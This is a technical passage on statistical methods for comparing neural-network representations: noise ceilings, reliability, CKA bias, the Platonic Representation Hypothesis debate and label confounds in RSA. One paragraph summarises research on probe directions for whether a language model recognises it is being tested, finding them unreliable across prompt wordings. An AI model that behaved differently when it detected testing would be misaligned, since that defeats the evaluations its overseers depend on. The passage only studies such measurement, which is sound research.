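If both measurements are noisy, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This helps interpret correlations near zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changed eight language models' answers to each question in a benchmark. The reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still appear as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were near zero, which noise alone can't explain, so the models were sensitive to irrelevant context on different questions.

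### What takes the place of the subject

For a network, what takes the place of the participants depends on the claim.

For claims that a network's geometry matches human similarity judgements, the human raters are the subjects. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) computes both bounds of the noise ceiling this way, from participants' brain responses and from their similarity judgements. The network can be a single fixed model, because the ceiling describes the human data.

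When the claim is about an architecture or a training method, the subjects are training runs with different seeds. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* found that image networks differing only in their seed had significantly different geometries, with differences about as large as those caused by training on images with different statistics. The differences came mostly from how individual images were arranged and less from the category centroids, which is encouraging for research that uses concept centroids. They also grew with depth. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* cites a consistency above 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the third layer of the image network AlexNet.

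A noise ceiling can account for variation across both human raters and training seeds. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each network to predict how authentic people find an image. It used the average correlation between the copies' predictions as the network's reliability. It then multiplied this by the reliability of the human ratings and took the square root to get the highest correlation to expect between the network's predictions and the ratings.

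When the claim is about one model, sets of prompts can serve as subjects. Each set contains every concept and gives one dissimilarity matrix, and we compute the bounds from these matrices as usual. Neuroscientists do something similar with repeated recordings. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* compares the distances between finger movements in each session with their average over all other sessions.

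The sets should differ in whatever the claim is supposed to hold across. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction is the average activation for prompts that announce a test, minus the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical tasks inside them. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

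A ceiling based on different tasks would be almost 1 here, suggesting that the direction is known almost exactly. A ceiling based on different wordings would be far lower, and more tasks can't close this gap. When Noël used such directions to rank four models by how well they recognise tests, the reliability of the ranking was 0.018 with one pair of wordings. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

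Splitting the activation dimensions into two halves doesn't give a noise ceiling either. *Geometric Stability* (2026) computes a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlates the two matrices, which measures whether the geometry is spread across many dimensions. Both matrices come from the same prompts, so they can correlate perfectly even if new prompts would not reproduce the pattern.

### When a ceiling is pointless

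When we compare a fixed template with Gemma's unembedding vectors, neither has measurement noise, so the noise ceiling is 1 and no correction is needed. The ceiling is also close to 1 for centroids computed from hundreds of varied prompts.

Ties in the template can still keep the correlation for a perfect ring below 1, as with the four seasons. For the seven weekdays, the highest possible Spearman correlation is 0.94, however many prompts we use. Ties can also bias comparisons between templates. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two simple templates that sorted objects into categories had significantly higher Spearman correlations with the data than the true matrix, and both fell within the ceiling's range. The true matrix scored higher than both when they used Kendall's τ_A, which counts the pairs of distances that are in the same order in both matrices and gives no credit for ties.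 Schütt and colleagues now recommend ρ_a, which is faster to compute and averages Spearman's correlation over random ways of breaking the ties.

At the other extreme, a lower bound near zero means the data contain little reliable geometry to explain. A score of 0.02 would be 67% of a ceiling of 0.03, but both numbers could easily be noise. A permutation test of whether an order exists doesn't need a ceiling, because noise reduces the test's power without making it invalid.

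### Concept directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Split-half reliability also applies to a single direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measures it for sentiment in three languages. The data for each language were 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics, and each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. The sentiment direction is the average difference between the activations for the pleased and annoyed messages.

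They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure reliability. They split the fifteen into groups of seven and eight, computed a direction from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two directions over 100 random splits. All four pairs on a topic stayed in the same group, so shared topics could not raise the cosine. The table gives the range over four models (AfroLlama and three sizes of Gemma 4), using activations at the last token.

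| Language | Split-half agreement | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 2.6 to 3.0 |

Said and colleagues tried other ways of dividing the topics between layer selection and measurement, and in all 77 comparisons they could complete, the languages kept this order. These comparisons reuse the same messages, so they aren't independent replications. The individual values were less stable. For example, agreement for Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

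The models split Yoruba words into more tokens, but three languages are too few to show that this causes the difference. The languages also differ in grammar and in how much of their text was in the models' training data. Each language had only three writers, who covered different topics, so differences between writers may explain some of the disagreement between topics.

Linear classifiers trained on the same activations did better than chance in every language. In the smallest Gemma model, the agreement for Yoruba was 0.10, but the classifier was 62.5% accurate. Both results are possible because a direction can be far from the true one and still be useful. Suppose that activations for pleased and annoyed messages are three standard deviations apart along the true direction, and that the noise is the same in all directions. A classifier that uses the true direction would be 93% accurate,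 and one that uses a direction with a cosine of only 0.3 to the true one would still be 67% accurate. But two such directions with independent errors would have a cosine of about 0.09 with each other. Accuracy can therefore show that the information is present, but not that we have found its direction. Said and colleagues suggest that agreement may also be low because different topics contain different clues to sentiment.

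A direction with high agreement can still reflect something other than the intended concept. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, averaging over all tokens gave an agreement of 0.94 at layer 2, but the direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with one that separated long messages from short ones, so it was a very reliable measure of length. Said and colleagues therefore excluded any layer where this cosine was 0.15 or more.

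The correction for attenuation can also fail for directions. Said and colleagues translated the Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, and compared the sentiment directions before and after. In all 15 comparisons, the cosine was higher than the formula predicts for two noisy measurements of the same direction. The formula assumes independent errors, but the retranslated messages shared peculiarities with the originals.

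Reliability also matters when we ask whether two concepts have different directions. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the direction from coldness to warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with the direction from indifference to empathy. To check that such neighbours are distinct, Scherbakov and colleagues computed each of their 1,036 directions twice, once from each half of the stories. In all three models, the distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise in that direction.

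### Generalising to new concepts

A result can be reliable across subjects and still depend on which concepts the researcher chose. Tan and Deng's best vision model matched the brain recordings better than a version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The difference was significant when they treated the participants as a random sample (p = 0.008), but not when they treated the 55 street scenes as a random sample (p = 0.13). The ranking of the two models would probably hold for other people viewing the same scenes, but it might change with different scenes.

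Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers ignore variation due to the choice of stimuli. They created pairs of models that were equally good on 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on a smaller random selection. With 40 subjects, tests that accounted only for variation between subjects found false differences in up to 60% of cases. False differences became more common as the number of subjects grew, because more subjects make it easier to detect an accidental advantage on the selected stimuli.

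Bootstrapping the concepts shows how much the score depends on which ones were selected. We draw a new set of the same size from the original concepts, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. Some concepts appear more than once in a draw. The distance between two copies of a concept is zero in both matrices, so every model would predict it correctly, and we have to leave those pairs out.

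To generalise to new subjects and new concepts together, we could resample both at once, but this counts the measurement noise three times. To see why, imagine a simplified study whose result is the average of a table with one row per subject and one column per concept. Each cell is the sum of a subject effect, a concept effect and independent noise. Each row has its own average noise, so resampling rows captures the noise as well as the differences between subjects. Resampling columns captures the noise again, along with the differences between concepts. Resampling both includes these two contributions and adds a third, from the particular cells that the two draws bring together. The three bootstrap variances are therefore approximately

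σ̂²(subjects) ≈ σ²(subjects) + σ²(noise)

σ̂²(concepts) ≈ σ²(concepts) + σ²(noise)

σ̂²(both) ≈ σ²(subjects) + σ²(concepts) + 3σ²(noise).

The correct total contains the noise once. Schütt and colleagues obtain it by combining the three estimates:

σ̂²(corrected) = 2(σ̂²(subjects) + σ̂²(concepts)) − σ̂²(both).

For example, suppose the true variances are 0.0004 for subjects, 0.0009 for concepts and 0.0005 for noise, a total of 0.0018. The three bootstraps give 0.0009, 0.0014 and 0.0028, and the formula gives 2 × 0.0023 − 0.0028 = 0.0018. The correction lowers the standard error from 0.053 to 0.042, so the test can detect smaller differences. In their simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 concepts.

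For a network, the rows of the table could be training seeds or sets of prompts. Few studies of large language models could include 20 seeds, but 20 sets of prompts are easy to produce. With prompt sets as rows, the result would apply to new prompts and new concepts in the same model.

### These seven weekdays or cycles in general

Some claims don't need to generalise to new concepts. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers, so there were no others to generalise to. The same is true of the claim that a model arranges the seven days of the week in a ring. Bootstrapping the days would be harmful, because seven random draws with replacement include only 4.6 different days on average.

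The claim that language models arrange cyclic concepts in rings is different, because its unit is the whole cycle. A study of the twelve months has a sample of one cycle, however many prompts it uses and however small its permutation p-value is. We would have to resample whole cycles, because resampling individual months would ignore that they belong to the same cycle, just as shuffling individual animals ignored their families.

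*Context Is King* found rings for weekdays, months and clock hours in their natural order. If cycles in general were as likely to have a negative ring score as a positive one, three randomly chosen cycles would all have positive scores one time in eight. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least five cycles, all with positive scores, which gives 1/32. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but researchers tend to pick familiar cycles that often appear in order in ordinary text. A researcher who wants the claim to include cycles such as the phases of the moon, the stages of cell division and the strokes of an engine should write the list of cycles before looking at any activations, and report all the results.

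## Chance levels when two models are compared

To test whether two models share a geometry, researchers give both models the same n items and compute a similarity score from the two sets of activations. Unrelated models can score above 0.8 on some popular measures, and the score rises with model size. Larger models may therefore seem to converge even if they have nothing in common.

### Three measures of similarity

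Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each model's mean activation. Let K(i, j) be the dot product of the activations for items i and j in the first model, and L(i, j) the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all i and j. It is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

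Procrustes distance is the distance left between two sets of points after rotating one to bring it as close as possible to the other. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a score by dividing it by the size of the second set and subtracting the result from 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses less information. For each item, we list the k most similar items in each model and compute the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all items. It does not depend on how close the neighbours are or how the more distant items are arranged.

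### What unrelated models score

Suppose the activations of two models, with widths d₁ and d₂, are independent random numbers with variance 1. The numerator of CKA is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix, which has one entry for each pair of coordinates. Each entry averages zero, but a covariance estimated from n items is never exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The expected sum is therefore

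d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

Dividing by the denominator gives the chance level. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation equivalent to

CKA(chance) ≈ √( d₁/(d₁ + n + 1) × d₂/(d₂ + n + 1) ).

For nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), the probability that an item on the first list is also on the second by chance. It does not depend on the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01.

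Width also inflates CKA when two models have some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of items, the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider, even if the true value is much lower. The table gives approximate values for 1,024 items and two models of equal width.

| Width | CKA, unrelated models | CKA, true value 0.25 | Ten nearest neighbours, unrelated models |
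|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Random points in a high-dimensional space form a nearly regular simplex, and we can rotate one regular simplex onto another of the same size however we pair their corners. CKA and Procrustes distance therefore indicate a good fit between any two such sets of points.

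Chance similarity is especially a problem for studies of concept geometry because they compare so few items. For seven random points in each of two models of width 4,096, the formula gives a CKA of 0.998. Nearest-neighbour overlap is also affected. With two neighbours chosen from the six other weekdays, its chance level is one third.

Real activations vary mostly in a limited number of directions, which lowers the chance level of CKA. The effective dimension (the participation ratio used earlier for surrogate data) replaces the width in the formula. With 50 effective dimensions and 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.05. But width still matters in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the correction they needed correlated at 0.88 with the pair's total width.

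RSA with a rank correlation largely avoids the problem. A correlation subtracts the average distance, so two sets of nearly equidistant points don't count as similar. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width.

### Correcting CKA with a formula

The bias in CKA comes from the terms with i = j, where an activation is multiplied by itself. These terms are positive for every item in both models, so the two tables always agree there. The bias in ordinary distances also came from multiplying an estimate by itself. Debiased CKA leaves out the i = j terms and adjusts the centring to match, so unrelated models score about zero on average.

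Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. Ordinary CKA changed little when they shuffled the photographs, so most of the score did not depend on how the brain responded to particular photographs. Debiased CKA fell to zero after shuffling. With the photographs in the correct order, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and reproduced the known match between early visual areas and early network layers, but it showed no alignment for magnetic recordings.

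Ordinary CKA can also rank brain areas by size. In the MRI data, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 photographs and a network layer of 100,000 features, random data of the same sizes would score about 0.76 for the visual cortex and 0.37 for the face-selective area. The visual cortex would seem about twice as similar to the network only because it has more voxels.

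Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe an error in the opposite direction. Electrodes record only a sample of the neurons in a brain area. The denominator of CKA includes each recorded neuron's product with itself, which makes it too large, so even debiased CKA is too low. If D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two populations, and q₁ and q₂ the numbers of neurons recorded, the result is the true value multiplied by about

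1 / √( (1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁) × (1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂) ).

For two perfectly aligned populations with 300 dimensions and 200 recorded neurons each, this gives 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that corrects for both limited stimuli and limited neurons.

With artificial networks we can usually record every unit, so we only need to correct for sampled neurons if we want to generalise to wider versions of the same network. In simulations with a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that Chun and colleagues' estimator, which applies this correction, stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA. This is probably because it treats noise in individual units as sampling error and removes it.

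### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at similar relations between things. They expected this convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

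For their main test, Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

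### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues repeated this test with a null model that randomly reassigns the captions to the images. The null keeps every activation, and therefore the width and effective dimension of both models, and destroys only the pairing. They computed the threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the observed score:

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ)).

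The calibrated score is 0 for any result below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. Calibration can change which pair of models looks more similar. For example, if a wide pair scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.62 and a narrow pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, their calibrated scores are 0.21 and 0.27, so the narrow pair looks more similar after calibration.

Following Huh and colleagues, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score. They used a max-statistic correction to account for this search. In simulations with unrelated models, the best uncorrected CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, while the calibrated score was stable.

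Searching over layers probably matters much less than width. If the scores of unrelated layer pairs were independent and normally distributed, the best of 300 would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 3,200 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. For ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, one standard deviation is about 0.001 if the items vary independently. Even the best of 3,200 unrelated pairs would then score about 0.013, far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found.

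The test compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, making 204 pairs. The next table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes result comes from only 48 pairs because calibrating that measure takes more computation. The Gaussian version of CKA replaces the dot product with a function that falls off quickly with distance.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
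|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled pairs on both global and local measures. Vision and language models therefore remained similar after calibration, but calibration removed much of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. This is a weaker claim, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

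The main evidence for the original hypothesis held up. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had relied on nearest neighbours and had found only a weak trend with CKA.

### Whether only local structure converges

The contrast between global and local measures is less certain than it appears in the table. Capability takes only 12 different values, one per language model, so the correlations are more uncertain than they would be if the 204 pairs were independent. A correlation of 0.45 could occur with or without a real trend.

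Debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, which disappeared afterward. Width bias can't explain this, because debiased CKA's chance level is about zero at any width. The cause must be that the shuffled scores spread more widely for some models than for others, or that the search over layers inflated some models' scores more than others'. Gröger and colleagues don't separate these effects.

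The choice of threshold matters little here, since Gröger and colleagues obtained the same pattern at 1%, 5% and 10%. The rescaling is a greater concern. In the random-number model used for the first table, it recovers the true CKA when both models have the same width but gives too low a value when the widths differ. For a vision model of width 768 and a true CKA of 0.20, the calibrated score would be 0.20 with a language model of width 1,024 and 0.13 with one of width 8,192. This could hide a real increase in CKA as language models get wider and the vision model stays the same. But the error depends on the effective dimension, and with effective dimensions of 50 and 100 it would be below 1%.

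RSA is a useful check because it is a global measure with little width bias. Koepke and colleagues applied the same calibration, including the search over layers, to RSA and CKA scores for the 19 language models in their version of the original set. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, explained 60% of the variance in calibrated RSA but only 21% in calibrated CKA. Performance at predicting Wikipedia text explained 69% and 32%, respectively. At least one global measure therefore still showed a strong trend with performance among these models after calibration.

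The claim that models agree on neighbours but not on local distances rests on Gaussian CKA with a very narrow kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²) with σ = 0.1, on which most pairs of models were not significantly similar. When activations are scaled to length 1, as in the protocol of Huh and colleagues, this kernel treats almost every item as similar only to itself. Koepke and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, one of the vision models. The kernel value at the corresponding distance is about two billionths. The measure therefore has almost no distances to compare, which also explains why its uncalibrated scores were near 1. With σ = 0.5, the similarity was significant.

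Newer models give another reason to doubt convergence. Koepke and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and alignment on the 19 original models and used it to predict the alignment of 36 more recent ones. For nearest-neighbour alignment, the predictions had some success when capability was measured by HellaSwag or text prediction. When it was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the predictions were worse than guessing the recent models' average alignment. With calibrated RSA and CKA, they were worse than guessing the average for all six capability measures. Alignment with DINOv2 seems to have levelled off, although a newer vision model might give a different result.

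### What the shuffled captions leave untested

Shuffling the captions is a weak null because almost any shared information is enough to reject it. Suppose the 1,024 images fall into 14 equal categories, such as buildings, animals and portraits, and each model's ten neighbours for an item are drawn at random from that item's category. Each category has about 73 items, so the expected overlap is 10/72, or 0.14. This is about 14 times the chance level and close to the score of 0.135 that Koepke and colleagues obtained for a typical pair of models. Two models that share only a rough sorting of the images can therefore reach published levels of alignment.

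*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, because researchers may otherwise mistake spurious correlations for representation. The category example shows that even an alignment that isn't spurious can be too coarse to support a claim about a shared model of reality.

The test is even easier to pass when items come in groups, as the animal families did when we shuffled labels. In the full Wikipedia collection, thousands of images have the caption "coat of arms", and many images appear more than once. Shuffling captions only within broad categories would test whether the agreement goes beyond those categories.

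Koepke and colleagues tested for finer agreement by adding more images. Among 1,024 items, ten neighbours make up about 1% of the set, so an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. With millions of items, the nearest neighbours in both models can be much closer matches.

| Neighbours per item | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
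| 1% of all items | 0.135 | About the same |

Comparisons between two vision models or two language models also became harder as the set grew, but single-neighbour overlap for models of the same family stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in sets of up to a million items, so the measure alone does not explain the drop between vision and language. The remaining vision-language overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but many of the remaining matches were near-copies that the researchers' filter had missed. They conclude that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is agreement about coarse categories.

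A low nearest-neighbour score can also come from the way a dataset pairs its items, even when the chance level is low. When Koepke and colleagues gave each caption up to 12 matching images instead of one, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while RSA and CKA barely changed. The overlap fell because an image's nearest neighbours were now other images for the same caption, while the caption's neighbours belonged to other images.

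The original captions are also very short, which limits the information about each image that a language model receives. When Gemini wrote new captions for the same 1,024 images, calibrated RSA rose from 0.48 for the shortest captions to 0.64 for long ones, and CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. The original captions gave lower scores than any of the new ones. The weak global alignment that Gröger and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to missing information in the captions.

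Longer captions stopped helping after about 250 words. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, RSA between vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. CKA reached 83% to 92%, because it gives most weight to the few directions with the largest variance. RSA was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all of them. Models of the same kind agreed on the smaller directions, so these were not simply noise.

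However, their comparison within classes doesn't fit the view that vision and language models share only coarse categories. They computed RSA separately for the photographs in each class, so that the models' ability to tell classes apart could not contribute to the agreement. Agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher share than for the whole collection. Both kinds of model may, for instance, represent two photographs of dogs on a beach as more similar to each other than to a photograph of a dog indoors. With detailed captions, the models seem to share a good deal of structure within categories, even though the nearest neighbour out of a million is rarely the same in both.

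## Confounded labels and unused structure

A chance-based null model can show that a geometry is related to the concept labels, but not that the concept is responsible. Labels covary with other properties of the text. The names of animals and tools, for example, may differ in frequency, length and number of tokens, and they appear in different sentence templates and in texts on different topics. A network that encodes any of these properties will also separate the two categories. Even a geometry that comes from the concept may have no effect on the model's output.

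### A category made of word frequency

Suppose a study uses ten animals and ten tools, and the animals happen to be more common words. The counts are invented.

| | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Tools | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose also that the network encodes only the frequency of these words, and places them on a line at 3 (common), 2 (medium) or 1 (rare). The average squared distance is then 0.98 within a category and 2.32 between categories. Of the 184,756 ways to label ten of the words as animals, only 1,020 separate the two groups at least this well, so p = 0.006.

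The permutation test worked correctly, because the labels are related to the activations. The other controls do little to rule out frequency either. Frequency is a stable property of a word, so the pattern survives cross-validation and has high split-half reliability. A classifier would sort about 80% of new animals and tools correctly if their frequencies followed the same pattern. An untrained network has random word vectors and no frequency code, so the trained network would beat that baseline too.

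### Matched words and restricted shuffles

The simplest remedy is to match the words by frequency, dropping some until each frequency level has as many animals as tools. This removes the difference in frequency but leaves only four animals and four tools, too few for a p-value below 1/35. The remaining words may also be unusual members of their categories.

Alternatively, we can keep all twenty words and shuffle the labels only within each frequency level. There are 8 × 6 × 8 = 384 such shuffles. In the frequency-only network they all give the same score, so p = 1. If the network also separated animals from tools at every level, the p-value could be as low as 1/384. A study of word categories in Pythia by He and colleagues used this kind of shuffle.

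The levels have to be narrow, or the animal words may still be more frequent than the tool words within a level. Each further property divides the words into smaller groups. Three levels each of frequency, length and token count give 27 groups for 20 words, and a group with one word can't be shuffled.

### Removing a confound from the distances

Partial correlation keeps every word and adjusts the dissimilarity matrices instead. Let x be the activation distances, y a template that marks which pairs come from different categories, and z the differences in frequency. The correlation between x and y after removing z is

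r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

In the example, differences in frequency level correlate at 0.40 with the category template. If the activation distances equal these differences exactly, controlling for the differences leaves no variation in the distances. But the researcher's word counts probably come from a different corpus than the model's training text. Suppose the measured differences correlate at 0.8 with the true ones, and their errors are unrelated to category. Controlling for the measured differences then lowers the correlation between activation distances and the category template only from 0.40 to 0.25, although the network has no category code.

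Partial correlation can also remove a real category code along with the confound, if the code produces distances that resemble the frequency differences. Variance partitioning measures this overlap by fitting each predictor alone and then both together. For example, suppose the activation distances correlate at 0.5 with category and 0.6 with frequency, and the two predictors correlate at 0.4. Together they explain 44% of the variance, of which 8% belongs only to category, 19% only to frequency, and 17% is shared by the two. Further analysis of the same distances cannot determine how much of the shared 17% is due to each predictor.

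Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, apply a similar correction when comparing two networks. Similar inputs tend to have similar activations in any network, especially in early layers, so two networks can agree simply because they received the same data. If K is a network's table of similarities between items and K⁰ is the same table for the raw inputs, they compute

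dK = K − αK⁰,

where α is the least-squares regression coefficient. They then apply CKA or RSA to what remains.

To test this, they made two random networks by separately adding heavy random noise to the weights of a trained image network. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of 0.95. After the correction, the related pair scored higher than the random pair, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43).

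Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test of whether networks trained on two different image collections were more similar than random pairs. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, the correction raised the share of related pairs that CKA detected from 24% to 50%, and the share that RSA detected from 2% to 25%. In the last four blocks, no version of either measure detected more than 4% of related pairs. The method assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, which Cui and colleagues found adequate, particularly in shallow layers. It also removes only the similarity that the researcher includes in K⁰. Pixel distances are an obvious choice for images, but for words the researcher would have to decide which properties to include.

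### Different features with the same distances

Two systems can have matching geometries while relying on different properties of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect and produced it deliberately. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and measured the distances between the categories. They then added one coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category, and arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the first network's geometry.

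Networks trained on the altered photographs learned to use only the pixel. They classified perfectly when it was present and were near chance without it. Yet when the test images included the pixel, their RSA scores with the ordinary network were close to the noise ceiling. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions did not match the ordinary network's geometry, or when the test images had no pixel.

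The same method worked with brain recordings. Networks that relied on a small patch matched activity in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, as well as networks trained on natural images did. In these experiments the researchers had copied the target geometry, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For human recordings they used only the category hierarchy, placing the pixels for animate things near one another and those for faces closer still. This was enough to match the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

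Concept studies often use hierarchical categories, and many confounding properties could vary along the same hierarchy. For example, two dog breeds probably have more similar names, contexts and frequencies than a dog and a hammer. However, Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such confounds caused any published result. They also doubt that regression or balanced stimuli can fully solve the problem, because the confounds in natural images are often unknown and may be present throughout the dataset.

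### A correctness direction that follows self-judgement

A better design uses cases where the concept and the confound predict opposite results. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this for directions meant to show whether a language model's answer is correct. Four models answered questions about mathematics and films, and a separate prompt asked each model whether its answer was right. Since a model usually labels its correct answers right and its incorrect ones wrong, a direction from incorrect to correct answers could reflect either correctness or the model's own label.

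The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu computed the direction of the average difference between correct and wrong answers in one subject and used it to score these cases in the other. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher. The probability that a random one outscored a random rejected correct answer was between 0.57 and 0.87.

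Lu then estimated a separate direction for each variable while balancing the other. The self-judgement direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones with probability 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction ranked correct answers above wrong ones with probability 0.17 to 0.44, so it also tended to follow self-judgement. The gap between the two directions was larger than the gaps obtained with shuffled labels or random directions. It remained when Lu adjusted for the length and probability of the answers.

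The models may still have information about correctness. If the two directions overlap and self-judgement has the larger effect, even a genuine correctness direction will rank the conflict cases wrongly. Lu also kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers and confident judgements about them, so we can't infer from the study how often correctness probes fail in ordinary use. But a researcher who had tested only against shuffled correctness labels could easily have concluded that a direction tracked the truth when it tracked the model's self-judgement.

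### Simple features take up more variance

Geometry can also hide features that a network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. Each network had to report the value of one digit, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. The networks learned both tasks perfectly. But in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to a later review by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

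A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. Keeping only those two components left the network's accuracy on the easy feature perfect but reduced its accuracy on the hard one to chance. Features that were rare in the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult common ones. Low explained variance for a rare concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

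Networks learn easy features first, which partly explains the gap. Training the hard feature first narrowed it. Hard features can also have several incompatible geometries. For example, if a network computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on, its two hidden units could detect "at least one is on" and "not both are on", or "only the first is on" and "only the second is on".

| Inputs | Hidden units, first solution | Hidden units, second solution |
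|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second on | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Only the first on | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Both on | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first solution, the two middle rows share a point and the outer rows are furthest apart. The second solution reverses this, and in both the other four distances are equal. The rank correlation between the two dissimilarity matrices is therefore −1, although both networks compute the same function.

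RSA can then rank networks by the wrong similarity. In the 2024 experiments, two networks trained on hard features sometimes looked more like a network that computed only easy features than like each other. The same problem affects noise ceilings based on agreement between subjects or training runs, because features that each network represents differently count as noise. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) reaches a related conclusion for deep linear networks, where RSA reliably reflects function only if further constraints allow a single similarity matrix.

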